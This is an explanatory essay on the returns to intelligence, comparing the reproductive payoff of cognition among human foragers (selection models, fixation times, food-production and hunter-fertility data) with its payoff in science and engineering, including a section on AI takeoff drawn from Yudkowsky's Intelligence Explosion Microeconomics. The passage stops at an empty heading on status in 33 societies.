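# Returns to intelligence: reproductive payoff among foragers and payoff in science, engineering and power

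## Two meanings of "returns to intelligence"

"Returns to intelligence" are the gains that come from being better at learning, reasoning and planning. Writers on human evolution usually mean gains in surviving descendants, while writers on artificial intelligence usually mean scientific results, new technology or an advantage over rivals. One person can do very well on one measure and poorly on another. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had an immense scientific output and one child.

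John von Neumann (1903–1957) moved from Europe to Princeton in 1930. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Bochner (1958) credits him with a definition of a physical "state" that quantum physicists adopted at once, and calls his long series of papers on algebras of operators his masterwork. In 1928 von Neumann set out the mathematical theory of games in twenty-five pages. He later wrote a treatise on the subject with Oskar Morgenstern, built his own electronic computer, advised the US armed forces on weapons and served on the Atomic Energy Commission. He had one child, his daughter Marina.

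One family cannot show how intelligence affects reproduction, and Yudkowsky concludes from the case only that gains in cognition might not pass into reproduction with perfect efficiency. People have small families for many reasons, and the number of children someone had in twentieth-century Princeton is weak evidence of how a hunter with the same gifts would have fared. As for the payoff in science, Bochner writes that other mathematicians who knew the topic could have done everything in von Neumann's celebrated theory of unbounded operators, and that one of them, Frederic Riesz, wondered in print what he himself had been doing all those years. If Riesz or someone else would have found the theory a few years later, von Neumann's extra ability gave mathematics the theory a few years sooner, which is worth less than the whole theory.

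### Capacity, setting and payoff

Cognitive capacity, written *c* in formulas, is how well a mind learns, reasons and plans across many kinds of problem. To illustrate this breadth, Yudkowsky notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had almost no cognitive capacity in this sense because its skill was limited to chess.

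What a given mental capacity achieves depends on the tasks at hand, the tools and knowledge available, and the number of other minds and rivals. Much of that knowledge comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone. Von Neumann, for example, drew on several centuries of other people's mathematics.

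Biologists measure reproductive payoff by relative fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring of a type divided by the population average. The fitness return is the change in relative fitness that comes with extra cognitive capacity in a given setting. If slightly cleverer people have 2.1 surviving children on average in a population that averages 2.0, their relative fitness is 1.05, and the fitness return on their extra cleverness is 0.05. Relative fitness is defined by the average of a type, which is another reason we can't infer the fitness return from one man having one child.

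The technological return is the change in scientific or engineering output that comes with extra intelligence. The strategic return is the change in the chance of beating rivals. The two differ when everyone improves at once. If every mathematician becomes abler, mathematics gains because anyone can use a new theorem, but if every general improves equally, each may win about as often as before. Von Neumann's work on weapons bears on the strategic return, though Bochner found it hard to judge what was original in it because most of the research was classified.

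Any of these returns can be total, marginal or net. The total return is the whole gain so far, and the marginal return is the gain from the next small addition. Yudkowsky imagines hunters who already think well enough to outwit the average deer. Their intelligence keeps them fed, so its total return is large, but a little more would not help them catch more deer, so its marginal return is close to zero. The net return is the gain minus the resources the extra capacity uses. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's metabolic energy, so a somewhat larger brain that didn't help a hunter catch more deer would leave the hunter worse off.

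### From effort to capacity to payoff

Yudkowsky splits the fitness return on a larger brain into two steps: how much cognition the added brain tissue gives, and how much fitness the added cognition gives. The same split works for any process that makes minds more capable, whether it is natural selection or AI research:

effort (*e*) → capacity (*c*) → payoff in a setting (*P*)

For natural selection, effort means generation after generation in which some variants out-reproduce others. For an AI laboratory it means researchers' time, experiments and computing power. The extra capacity per unit of effort is the production return. The payoff per unit of extra capacity is a fitness, technological or strategic return, depending on what one counts. Over a small step the two multiply:

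d*P*/d*e* = (d*c*/d*e*) × (d*P*/d*c*)

To illustrate how the terms differ, suppose that one unit of effort adds 2 points of capacity. Each point raises the number of surviving children by 0.1% among foragers and the number of discoveries by 5% in a laboratory. One unit of effort would then yield 0.2% more children among foragers and 10% more discoveries in the laboratory. We could not work out the 5% or the 2 points from the 0.1%, because the three numbers measure different things.

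The overall return also does not show how much each step contributed. If a lineage gained little fitness from larger brains, more tissue may have added little cognition, or it may have added a good deal of cognition that made little difference to survival. Yudkowsky runs into this problem with recent human evolution. Some people with above-average heads were born without killing their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living humans, so larger brains were probably possible and selection did not push hard for them. That puts a ceiling on the fitness return from brain size but does not show which of the two steps kept it low.

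Inferring one link from another therefore requires a further premise, and some such premises are reasonable. For example, natural selection can favour an ability with biological drawbacks only where the ability helps its bearers leave descendants. If selection built up human cognitive capacity, that capacity must therefore have had a net reproductive benefit at the time. How large the benefit was, and how much the capacity would help in a physics department, remain open questions.

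### Dates and brain sizes

Almost all the evidence on large cognitive gains in nature comes from one lineage, so the main facts of its history matter for everything that follows. The oldest fossil species that researchers have placed on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, lived about seven million years ago. If that placement is right, the split is at least as old. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, compiled average volumes for the space inside the skull, which stands in for brain size in fossils:

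| Species | Mean volume (ml) | Specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, living | 405 | not given |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 15 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene (the last ice ages) | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | 1,330 | over 500 |

Living humans have brains about 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky's figure of "around four times" fits a comparison between ice-age humans and the earliest members of the human lineage, whose brains were smaller than a modern chimpanzee's.

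Hominin brains grew late in the lineage's history. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-evaluates 193 fossils and finds that cranial volumes stayed at or below roughly 500 ml until about two million years ago, then rose in the genus *Homo*. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* cites a model that dates the change in trend to 2.1 million years ago. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* dates the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago and notes that the human brain has the same gross anatomy as the chimpanzee's.

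People began farming roughly ten thousand years ago. Modern science began in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and people first landed on the Moon in 1969. *Homo sapiens* therefore lived entirely by foraging for about 97% of its existence and has practised science for little more than 0.1% of it.

Brain volume is only a rough guide to cognitive capacity. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people do. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml. Tattersall and colleagues stress that brain growth along the human lineage was episodic and irregular. The first stone tools appeared more than 2.8 million years ago without any matching growth in the brain, and the average *Homo sapiens* brain has shrunk by about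 11% since the ice ages. Among living people, Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at around 0.3, and warns that childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of it. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain processes information, and less of it in brain size.

### Takeoff

People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and engineering in nearly everything except their own brains. Yudkowsky notes that nobody has been able to use the gains from agriculture or computing to enlarge a human brain or speed up its neurons. AI may be different. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". AI research is itself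 a kind of scientific output, so part of the technological return becomes new effort, and the chain forms a loop.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how abrupt it would be. Forecasters call a takeoff continuous if it follows the path they would have predicted from earlier progress, and discontinuous if it rises far above that path.

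Yudkowsky describes the possibilities using the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, which is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. An AI's self-improvement would fade in the same way if its returns diminished steeply. Suppose that *w* units of work yield an improvement of log(*w*), and that the AI puts this improvement back into the work, which raises the total improvement to log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the total rises from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

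If *k* is slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up economic growth as machines took over a growing share of the world's thinking. Yudkowsky loosely associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy would come to double in a month to a year. Yudkowsky expects *k* to be well above 1 and a single AI project to pull far ahead of everyone else, but he leaves open whether its rise would take years or seconds.

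The time each round takes matters as much as the return on it. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942, the first human-made critical reaction, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same arithmetic applies to AI, though Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before each improvement improves far more slowly than one that can rewrite its own software, even if each improvement is equally large.

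Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so people on both sides of the dispute can turn to human evolution for evidence. One argument is that extra intelligence brought human ancestors only modest gains in surviving children over millions of years of natural selection, and that intelligence beyond the human level should therefore bring an AI only modest gains.

Yudkowsky defends a version of the opposing argument, which is that a small change to an ape's brain, which roughly tripled its volume but kept the same basic plan, took our lineage from foraging in forests to landing on the Moon. On this view, a comparable step beyond the human brain should carry an AI as far past us as we are past chimpanzees.

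## Fitness returns: how natural selection rewards a cognitive ability

Both arguments start from the fact that natural selection favored abilities that added surviving offspring. How many offspring an ability adds depends on its drawbacks, how many rivals also have it, and who else benefits from it. Any of these can keep the fitness return small even when the ability accomplishes a great deal.

### Where a costly ability stops growing

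A larger brain can help an animal find more food, but it also uses more energy. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, treat the brain as an investment made early in life that brings returns later. During a baby's first year, about 65% of its resting energy goes into growing and running its brain, while the skills that depend on that brain can take decades to mature.

In their model, a brain of size *K* costs *C*(*K*) in energy, and each extra unit costs more than the last. A larger brain raises the energy that its owner produces in later life, but each extra unit adds less than the last. The type that comes to dominate is the one whose descendants multiply fastest. In a population of constant size, its brain satisfies

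*p* × d*V*/d*K* = *C*′(*K*)

where *V* is the surplus energy that someone who survives infancy can expect to produce over a lifetime, and *p* is the chance of surviving infancy. The left side is the lifetime benefit of slightly more brain and the right side is its cost. Someone with a smaller brain misses gains that would more than pay for themselves, and someone with a larger brain spends more energy than the extra tissue brings in.

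Yudkowsky points out that a species near equilibrium should get about as much fitness from one more unit of metabolic energy in the brain as from one more unit in the immune system. If the immune system gave more, mutations that moved energy there would spread until the two returns were about equal.

A made-up example shows how little the marginal return at the optimum has to do with the total. Let *W* be the natural logarithm of fitness, so that a difference of 0.01 in *W* means roughly 1% more surviving children, and let

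*W*(*c*) = 0.3 ln *c* − 0.3 *c*

The first term is the gain from cognitive capacity and the second is the loss. The slope of *W* is 0.3/*c* − 0.3, which is zero at *c* = 1, so capacity settles there. Now suppose that a person's technical output in a setting with laboratories and libraries depends on the same capacity. The table shows two assumptions about how.

| Capacity *c* | Fitness compared with *c* = 1 | Output if proportional to *c* | Output if proportional to *c*⁴ |
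|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.6% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | −0.16% | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | −0.14% | 1.1 | 1.46 |
| 2.0 | −8.8% | 2.0 | 16 |

A forager with 10% more capacity than the optimum has about 0.14% fewer surviving children, because the benefit term rises by 0.0286 and the cost term by 0.0300. The total return to capacity is still large, since a forager at the optimum (*c* = 1) has 52% more surviving children than one with a tenth of that capacity, even with the higher running costs.

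The same 10% increase in capacity would raise technical output by 10% if output were proportional to capacity, and by 46% if output rose as the fourth power of capacity. We could not distinguish these cases even with complete fitness data, because fitness is the same in both, so finding the exponent requires separate measurements of technical output.

Near an optimum, the loss from a small deviation grows with the square of the deviation. Someone with 1% more capacity than the optimum loses only about 0.0015% of fitness in this example, so people can differ a good deal in capacity with almost no difference in family size. At the optimum, *c* = 1, the net marginal return is zero because the benefit of a small increase in capacity exactly offsets the loss from the extra energy it uses. The gross return can still be substantial. A forager who gained 10% more capacity without using any more energy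 would have about 2.9% more children.

This assumes that selection has had enough time to reach the optimum and that nothing has blocked it. Suppose instead that babies with heads above a certain size could not be born, and that this limit held capacity at *c* = 0.5. Ten per cent more capacity would then raise fitness by about 1.4%, and the return would stay at that level as long as the limit held. Difficult births could set such a limit, though Yudkowsky, for the reasons already given, doubts that ordinary human heads are close to it.

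### What a growing brain implies

Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little further benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Selection in the human lineage instead enlarged the brain for a long time, so Yudkowsky concludes that better cognition still increased fitness at the margin and that larger brains still produced better cognition. Economists call the same pattern the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting, for example, can lead people to spend more on light in total.

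The worked example shows what this inference requires. Let *k* be the energy used per unit of capacity, so that *W* = 0.3 ln *c* − *kc*. The optimum is then *c* = 0.3/*k*, and the brain's total energy use, *kc*, is 0.3 for any *k*. A more efficient brain design therefore raises capacity but leaves total energy use unchanged. For energy use to grow, benefits must taper off more slowly than a logarithm, or the setting must change so that added capacity brings a larger benefit than before.

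Kaplan and Robson favour a change of setting as the explanation for brain growth. In their model, a shift to surroundings where learning matters more lowers what people produce when young and raises what they produce later. They prove that this increases both the best brain size and the energy worth spending on staying alive, because a longer life gives more time to recover the investment. They propose that savanna hunting and gathering had this effect on early *Homo*. If they are right, part of the growth in brain size came from a change in tasks, so that growth is weaker evidence of how benefits rise with capacity when tasks stay the same. Yudkowsky himself thinks brain growth gives very little quantitative information about the shape of the curve.

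### Rivals who improve too

*Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics* (Orr, 2009) distinguishes individual, absolute and relative fitness. Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring that a type can expect. Relative fitness compares that number with the population average, and it determines which gene variants spread. If mild winters raise every family from 2.0 surviving children to 2.4, this does not make any variant more common.

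In the main model of Uecker and Hermisson (2011), *On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment*, carriers of a beneficial variant reproduce a little more often than their rivals, and each extra offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The variant can therefore spread from one carrier to everyone while the population stays the same size.

Contests make the difference between relative and absolute gains easy to see. Suppose two people with capacities *a* and *b* compete for a hunting ground, and the first wins with probability

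*a*¹⁰ / (*a*¹⁰ + *b*¹⁰)

The exponent of 10 is an assumption that makes the contest sensitive to small differences. Someone with a 5% advantage wins about 62% of the time, because 1.05¹⁰ is 1.63 and 1.63/2.63 is 0.62. If everyone gains 5%, the factors cancel and each side again wins 50% of the time.

A contest between rivals can spread an ability that leaves everyone worse off. If the gap between winning and losing is worth 10% of average fitness, winning 62% of contests instead of 50% adds 1.2%. If the extra food needed to support the ability lowers fitness by 0.5%, the abler type has a net advantage of 0.7% over its rivals. It keeps that advantage however common it becomes, and eventually replaces them. Everyone then wins half the contests, as before, but has 0.5% lower fitness because of the extra food needed.

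The geneticist Sewall Wright recognised that selection can lower average fitness in this way when fitness depends on what others do. A two-type model in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* splits the change in average fitness into the advantage of the spreading type and the average effect of its spread on everyone. In the contest above, the advantage is 0.7% and the effect of facing abler rivals is −1.2%. The sum is −0.5%, which equals the direct loss of fitness from the extra capacity.

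The "fundamental theorem" of Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, gives the rate at which natural selection raises average fitness. Fisher grouped everything that pulls fitness back down under "deterioration of the environment". *The purpose of adaptation* explains that George Price later showed that the theorem is mathematically sound but covers only the part of the change due to selection itself. The article uses selfishness to illustrate the rest of the change. Each individual does better by being more selfish, so selfish types spread, but as everyone becomes more selfish, they all have fewer offspring.

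An individual's environment includes rivals of its own species. *The stagnation paradox*, an account of how several fields rediscovered this point, describes a trait that keeps improving while average fitness stays roughly level, because each individual's competitors have improved too. Other species can have the same effect. For example, a hunter who gets better at tracking deer may face deer that are getting better at escaping. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, Fisher thought evolutionary change in associated organisms probably mattered more than changes in climate.

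Flat fitness in a population over time is poor evidence that an ability had no effect. The ability may have changed the outcome of every contest between an abler person and a less able one, but the effect could no longer be seen once the less able type had died out.

### Who gains from an invention

Gains from an invention can be hard to see because other people can use it, just as gains in contests are hard to see because rivals match them. Suppose the time and failed attempts needed to develop a new way of treating arrow shafts lower the inventor's fitness by 1% of normal, and using it raises anyone's fitness by 10% of normal. If nobody copies it, the inventor has a fitness of 1.09 and everyone else has 1.00. If everyone copies it, the inventor still has 1.09, but the copiers have 1.10. The inventor's fitness is then about 0.9% lower than the copiers', even though the technique has raised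 everyone's fitness by at least 9%.

The inventor does as well as the others on average when 90% of them copy. The same is true if everyone copies, but only after a tenth of their reproductive life has passed, because the copiers then gain 9% on average. Inventors do better if their relatives copy first, because relatives carry many of the same genes. An invention that stays within one band also helps that band to grow at its neighbours' expense, and inventors share in that growth even if they do slightly worse than their companions.

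Suppose some people inherit a taste for tinkering that lowers their fitness by 1% each generation, and everyone immediately copies what they make. If the taste is rare, it falls to a little over a third of its original frequency in 100 generations, or about 2,500 years at 25 years a generation. Measuring only the tinkerers' relative fitness would show a negative return on inventiveness, even though the whole group lives better because of their inventions.

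People do tinker, so ancestral copying was probably slower or less complete than in the example, or tinkering had private benefits such as skill and reputation. The example also suggests that an ability to learn from others might raise fitness more than an ability to invent, since copiers get the whole 10% without having to invent anything. Models of social learning show when that holds. Natural selection can build up a talent for inventing only in proportion to the share of the benefit that stays with the inventor and close kin, whatever the inventions are worth to everyone else.

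### More food becomes more people

Even a gain that the whole population keeps raises average family size only briefly. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the food supply limits it. If a valley feeds 1,000 people and a better technique raises its yield by 10%, couples can raise more than two surviving children for a while. At 2.1 per couple, the population reaches 1,100 in about two generations. Food per person and average family size then return to their earlier levels.

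Couples would average 2.0 surviving children both before the invention and a century later. The technique's benefit would show up as 100 extra people, which is an increase in population density and not in fitness.

Kaplan and Robson observe that average human population growth over the past two million years must have been close to zero. At 25 years a generation, that period spans about 80,000 generations, and growth of even 0.1% per generation would have multiplied the population by more than 10³⁴. Their model imposes zero growth as a condition, which they justify by making food production and survival depend on population density. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* discusses the same puzzle in Fisher's work, where selection constantly raises average fitness yet populations on the whole do not grow. It also explains the puzzle by density, since populations grow when small and shrink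 when large, even without genetic change.

A population with zero average growth can still go through long periods of growth and collapse. A band recovering from a drought could have plentiful food for generations, and during that time better techniques would increase family size. Under Malthusian limits these absolute gains were temporary, and how long they lasted depended on how often disasters reduced the population.

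### How fast an advantage spreads

A small reproductive advantage can be enough to change a whole species. Geneticists write *s* for the advantage of a new gene variant, so that a carrier leaves 1 + *s* times as many offspring as a non-carrier. A variant has reached fixation when everyone carries it.

Most new variants never get that far, because a variant starts as a single copy and luck usually removes it. Suppose the number of copies that each copy leaves in the next generation is random, follows a Poisson distribution and averages 1 + *s*. Let *x* be the chance that the line never dies out. The line dies out only if every branch from the first copy dies out, which gives

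1 − *x* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*x*)

For small *s* the right side is close to 1 − (1 + *s*)*x* + *x*²/2, and solving for *x* gives

probability of fixation ≈ 2*s*

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new beneficial variant's chance of spreading is about twice its advantage. A variant with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has only about a 6% chance of spreading each time it arises. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new variant with a small advantage has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

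Uneven family sizes lower the chance that a beneficial mutation spreads through the population. The more general formula in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* divides 2*s* by the variance in offspring number. If a few people have many children and most have few, so that the variance is twice the Poisson value, the chance for a mutation with a 3% advantage drops from 6% to 3%.

The time that a successful variant needs follows from a similar calculation. In each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + *s*. In a population of *N*, that ratio starts near 1/*N*, with one carrier, and ends near *N*, with one non-carrier left. The total growth is a factor of *N*², so

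generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln *N* / *s*

Yudkowsky calculates in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) that a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage takes 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years, to reach fixation in a population of 500,000. With a 1% advantage and a population of one million, fixation takes 2,763 generations.

The formula is approximate. Roberts and Josephs (2026), in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, use a version that counts gene copies, which gives about 970 generations for the first case. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2019) reports that the simple formulas are inaccurate when a variant is very rare or nearly universal, and that actual times can vary widely around the average even in very large populations. Halving the advantage *s* still doubles the time, whereas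 a population ten times larger adds only about 150 generations at *s* = 3%.

A 3% advantage would be hard to detect in the field. It means 2.06 surviving children instead of 2.00. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a researcher would need records of about 4,400 people of each type for that gap to reach two standard errors. On an evolutionary timescale, though, a 3% advantage is strong selection, because 875 generations is only about 1% of the time since hominin brains began their main growth.

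Random drift, the chance variation in who leaves offspring, outweighs only much smaller advantages. Joshi and colleagues put the boundary at about 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. For an effective size of 10,000 people, that is an advantage of about 0.005%.

They also studied variants that change the surroundings for carriers and non-carriers alike, as a warning call does. In their model, the shared benefit enlarges the whole population. This can greatly improve a variant's chance of fixation, especially if the growth comes while the variant is still rare and most likely to be lost by chance. But the boost has to be large relative to the starting population. Any given proportional boost stops mattering once that population is big enough, and the chance of fixation returns to 2*s*. In the version of the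 model where population size rises linearly with the variant's frequency, a variant with a 1% private advantage that arises among 10,000 people would have to enlarge the population by far more than a hundredfold to improve its chances much. In an isolated band of 100, a far smaller boost would help.

Inventions spread much faster than genes. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky compares a gene to a Henry Ford with no investors or imitators, who makes one car, sells it, buys parts for 1.01 more cars and carries on until he has a million. Other firms copied the real Ford. People could likewise copy a useful way of hafting a spear, spreading it through a band in a season, while a gene that had helped someone think of it would need tens of thousands of years to reach everyone.

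### Three meanings of "modest returns"

People who call the evolutionary returns to intelligence modest may mean that the selection gradient was small, that the brain grew slowly, or that it stopped growing. The evidence for each claim is different.

The selection gradient is the fitness return to an ability, measured as a slope among people living in one place and time. Suppose 10% more capacity led to 1% more surviving children. A variant with that effect would take about 69,000 years to spread through a population of a million. In two million years, 29 such variants could spread one after another, compounding to a sixteenfold increase in capacity. A small gradient can therefore produce a large change if it persists. But a gradient can also be small because the population is already near its optimum, or because rivals and imitators have taken the gains, and in those cases it doesn't measure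 what the ability accomplishes.

Hominin cranial volume tripled over about two million years, an average growth of roughly 0.0014% per generation. That is far slower than selection on a single variant with a 1% advantage, but the wait for a mutation that goes on to spread can account for much of the gap. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* estimates that a given mutation might recur only once in 100 generations in a population of a million. With a 6% chance of spreading each time, the average wait is about 1,700 generations, roughly twice as long as the mutation then takes to spread.

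Improvements that depend on one another take even longer to evolve. If variant B gives a 5% advantage only to people who also carry A, and 1% of people carry A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. B is unlikely to spread until A is common. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why the human brain still looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, even if selection on cognition became far more intense in our lineage. A population could also have stayed close to an optimum that moved slowly, as would happen if the savanna niche gradually became more demanding. Brain size would then have grown at the pace of ecological change, and the selection gradient would have been near zero at any given moment.

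Yudkowsky takes the continued growth of the human brain as evidence that the returns on successive mutations did not collapse. A mutation with a thousandth of the usual advantage would in practice not spread, so each mutation that built the brain must have given a meaningful advantage. This is a good argument about fitness, but he recognizes that conclusions about cognition don't follow directly from it. If people choose partners who seem even slightly cleverer, a small cognitive difference can bring a large reproductive reward, whereas being slightly better at an engineering problem brings no such gain. Contests also magnify small differences. If the odds of winning scale with the tenth power of relative capacity, a 5% edge raises the chance of winning from 50% to 62%, though it would help someone digging roots alone much less.

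Human brains stopped growing, which implies that the net marginal fitness return on a larger brain had fallen to zero or below by then. The average *Homo sapiens* brain has even shrunk since the ice ages. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the fitness return on further cognition levelled off so sharply that more efficient brain designs now save energy instead of adding capacity. He stresses that people need not have become less intelligent, since a smaller, more efficient brain can do the same work.

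Where growth stops depends on the energy that capacity requires as well as its benefit. In the worked example, capacity stopped at *c* = 1 because the energy for each unit offset 0.3 of the benefit. If food became plentiful enough to halve that offset, capacity would stop at *c* = 2 with no change in what cognition could do. If technical output were proportional to the fourth power of capacity, people at the new stopping point would produce sixteen times as much.

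## What skill and knowledge gained foragers in children

Kaplan and Robson's model treats the brain as an early investment whose benefits come late in life. Anthropologists' records of how much food foragers bring home at each age support the model, and are evidence about the total return to having a human brain. Other fieldworkers counted the children of skilled and unskilled men in the same community, which gives evidence about the marginal return to being somewhat more able than one's neighbours.

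### Learning to get difficult food

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) propose in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* that early *Homo* moved to foods that are rich in energy but hard to obtain. In ten modern foraging societies, people got on average about 60% of their food energy from hunting, 32% from foods they had to extract, such as roots, nuts and honey, and 8% from foods they could pick. Wild chimpanzees spend about 95% of their feeding time on foods they can pick. The human figures measure energy and the chimpanzee figure measures time, but that difference could hardly explain the gap between 8% and 95%.

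Children need years to learn to get difficult food, and they eat more than they bring in while they learn. Kaplan and colleagues call what a body builds up in this period "embodied capital", which includes strength, skill, knowledge and social ties. In their model a young animal grows and learns for *t* years and then reproduces. The energy it can expect to put into reproduction is

*W* = e^(−*μt*) × (1 − *λ*) × *P* / (*μ* − *g*)

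Here *μ* is the yearly risk of death, so e^(−*μt*) is the chance of surviving the learning period. *P* is the energy an adult produces at the end of that period, *λ* is the share of energy spent on staying alive, and *g* is the yearly growth in production that comes from practice. Another year of learning raises *P*, but the learner may die childless during that year. The best time to stop learning is when one more year would raise *P* by the same percentage as the yearly risk of death. A year that raises production by 2% is therefore worthwhile at a 1% risk, roughly the lowest foragers face at any age, but not at 3.5%, the lowest for chimpanzees.

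Practice in adulthood also has a large effect on lifetime output. With a 2.5% yearly risk of death and no growth in output, an adult can expect to produce 40 times the first year's output over a lifetime. If output grows by 1% a year, this rises to 67 times. Long learning and long life therefore each make the other more worthwhile, as in Kaplan and Robson's model.

### Food production by age

In 2000 only three foraging populations had records of food production by age and sex: the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of lowland South America and the Hadza of Tanzania. Researchers weighed everything the Ache and Hiwi brought in. For Hadza women and children they estimated plant food from sampled yields and foraging time, and the resulting total of about 3,400 calories per person per day is probably too high. Kaplan and Robson compare foragers with wild chimpanzees as follows:

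| | Human foragers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving to age 15 | 60% | 35% |
| Further years expected at age 15 | 38 | 15 |
| Share of lifetime food energy eaten by age 15 | 22% | 43% |
| Share of lifetime food energy produced by age 15 | 4% | 40% |
| Peak daily surplus, in calories | about 1,750, at about age 45 | about 250, females only |

Foragers eat more than they produce for about their first 20 years. Kaplan and Robson calculated that if people produced food on the human schedule but died at chimpanzee rates, they would on average produce less over their lifetimes than they ate, and so could not make up for the food others had given them as children.

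Foragers reach peak output later for foods that are harder to get. Ache children under three can gather some fallen fruits at 30% of the best adult rate. Daily output peaks in the mid to late teens for fruit, in the late twenties for honey and palm starch, and at about 35 for meat. An Ache boy of 10 gets about 1% as much meat per hour of hunting as a man at his peak, and a man of 20 gets 25%. Among the Hiwi, the figures are 16% and 50%.

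A man of 20 is close to full size, so learning probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Kaplan and colleagues add that young Ache men who grew up on reservations hunt much less successfully with traditional weapons than older men who grew up in the forest. Their data are unpublished, and the younger men may also have had less reason to practise.

Hunting skill varies less with age in a much larger dataset. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. Their average hunter peaks at 33, but he already has 89% of his maximum skill at 18 and doesn't fall below that level until after 56. They estimate skill separately from labour and technology, so the 89% is not directly comparable with the Ache and Hiwi yields per hour. Still, they did not find the distinct middle-age peak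 that earlier Ache studies reported. Skill peaked after physical maturity at every site, as the theory predicts, but most of the learning seems to happen before adulthood.

Comparisons with other primates also partly support the theory. Across 91 species, Kaplan and Robson found larger brains in species with larger home ranges, after controlling for body size and for whether the species was a prosimian, a monkey or an ape. They had also expected species that eat more fruit to have larger brains, but found no significant effect.

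An adult forager's peak surplus is about seven times that of a female chimpanzee. This gap reflects the whole human way of life, including weapons, fire, food sharing and techniques learned from earlier generations. It suggests that the total return to human cognition was large, but it doesn't show how much an extra 10% of cognitive capacity would have benefited one forager.

### Whether better hunters have more children

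Differences within a community come closer to that marginal return. *Why do good hunters have higher reproductive success?* (Smith 2004) reviewed data from the Ache, the Hadza, the !Kung of southern Africa, the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia and the Meriam of the Torres Strait. In all five societies, better hunters had higher reproductive success than other men after allowing for age.

*Hunting, Social Status and Biological Fitness* (Gurven and von Rueden, 2006) reports that Meriam men who hunt turtles have almost twice as many surviving children as men who do not. Lamalera harpooners have about twice the fertility of other men, though men there who hunt often have only slightly more children than men who hunt rarely. The figures for turtle hunters and harpooners compare a specialist group with everyone else, so they do not show what a small improvement in skill would bring.

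Two studies found no reproductive advantage for better hunters. One covered six Kutse hunters in the Kalahari and did not control for age. In the other, Gurven and von Rueden reanalysed data on 12 Kubo hunters in Papua New Guinea and found no significant link between hunting performance and number of surviving children. In a sample of 12, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.2.

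Smith lists five possible reasons for the link between hunting skill and having more children. Good hunters may feed their own families better, receive favours from the people they give meat to, or receive help from the wider community in return for their generosity. Hunting may also advertise a man's qualities to potential mates and allies. Finally, good hunters may have other traits, such as vigour or intelligence, that independently help them have children. Gurven and von Rueden add that causation may run the other way, because a man with more children to feed has more reason to hunt.

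The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes argued that men hunt largely to show off, since the whole camp shares large game. Kaplan and colleagues reply that hunters can control who gets the meat. The Ache share widely on long forest treks, but on reservations they give even large game mainly to preferred partners. The dispute affects how to interpret the fitness return to hunting skill. If skill brings children more food, it can raise the number who survive in the whole group. If it mainly wins mates, a good hunter's extra children are ones that other men would have fathered.

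### Status in 33 societies

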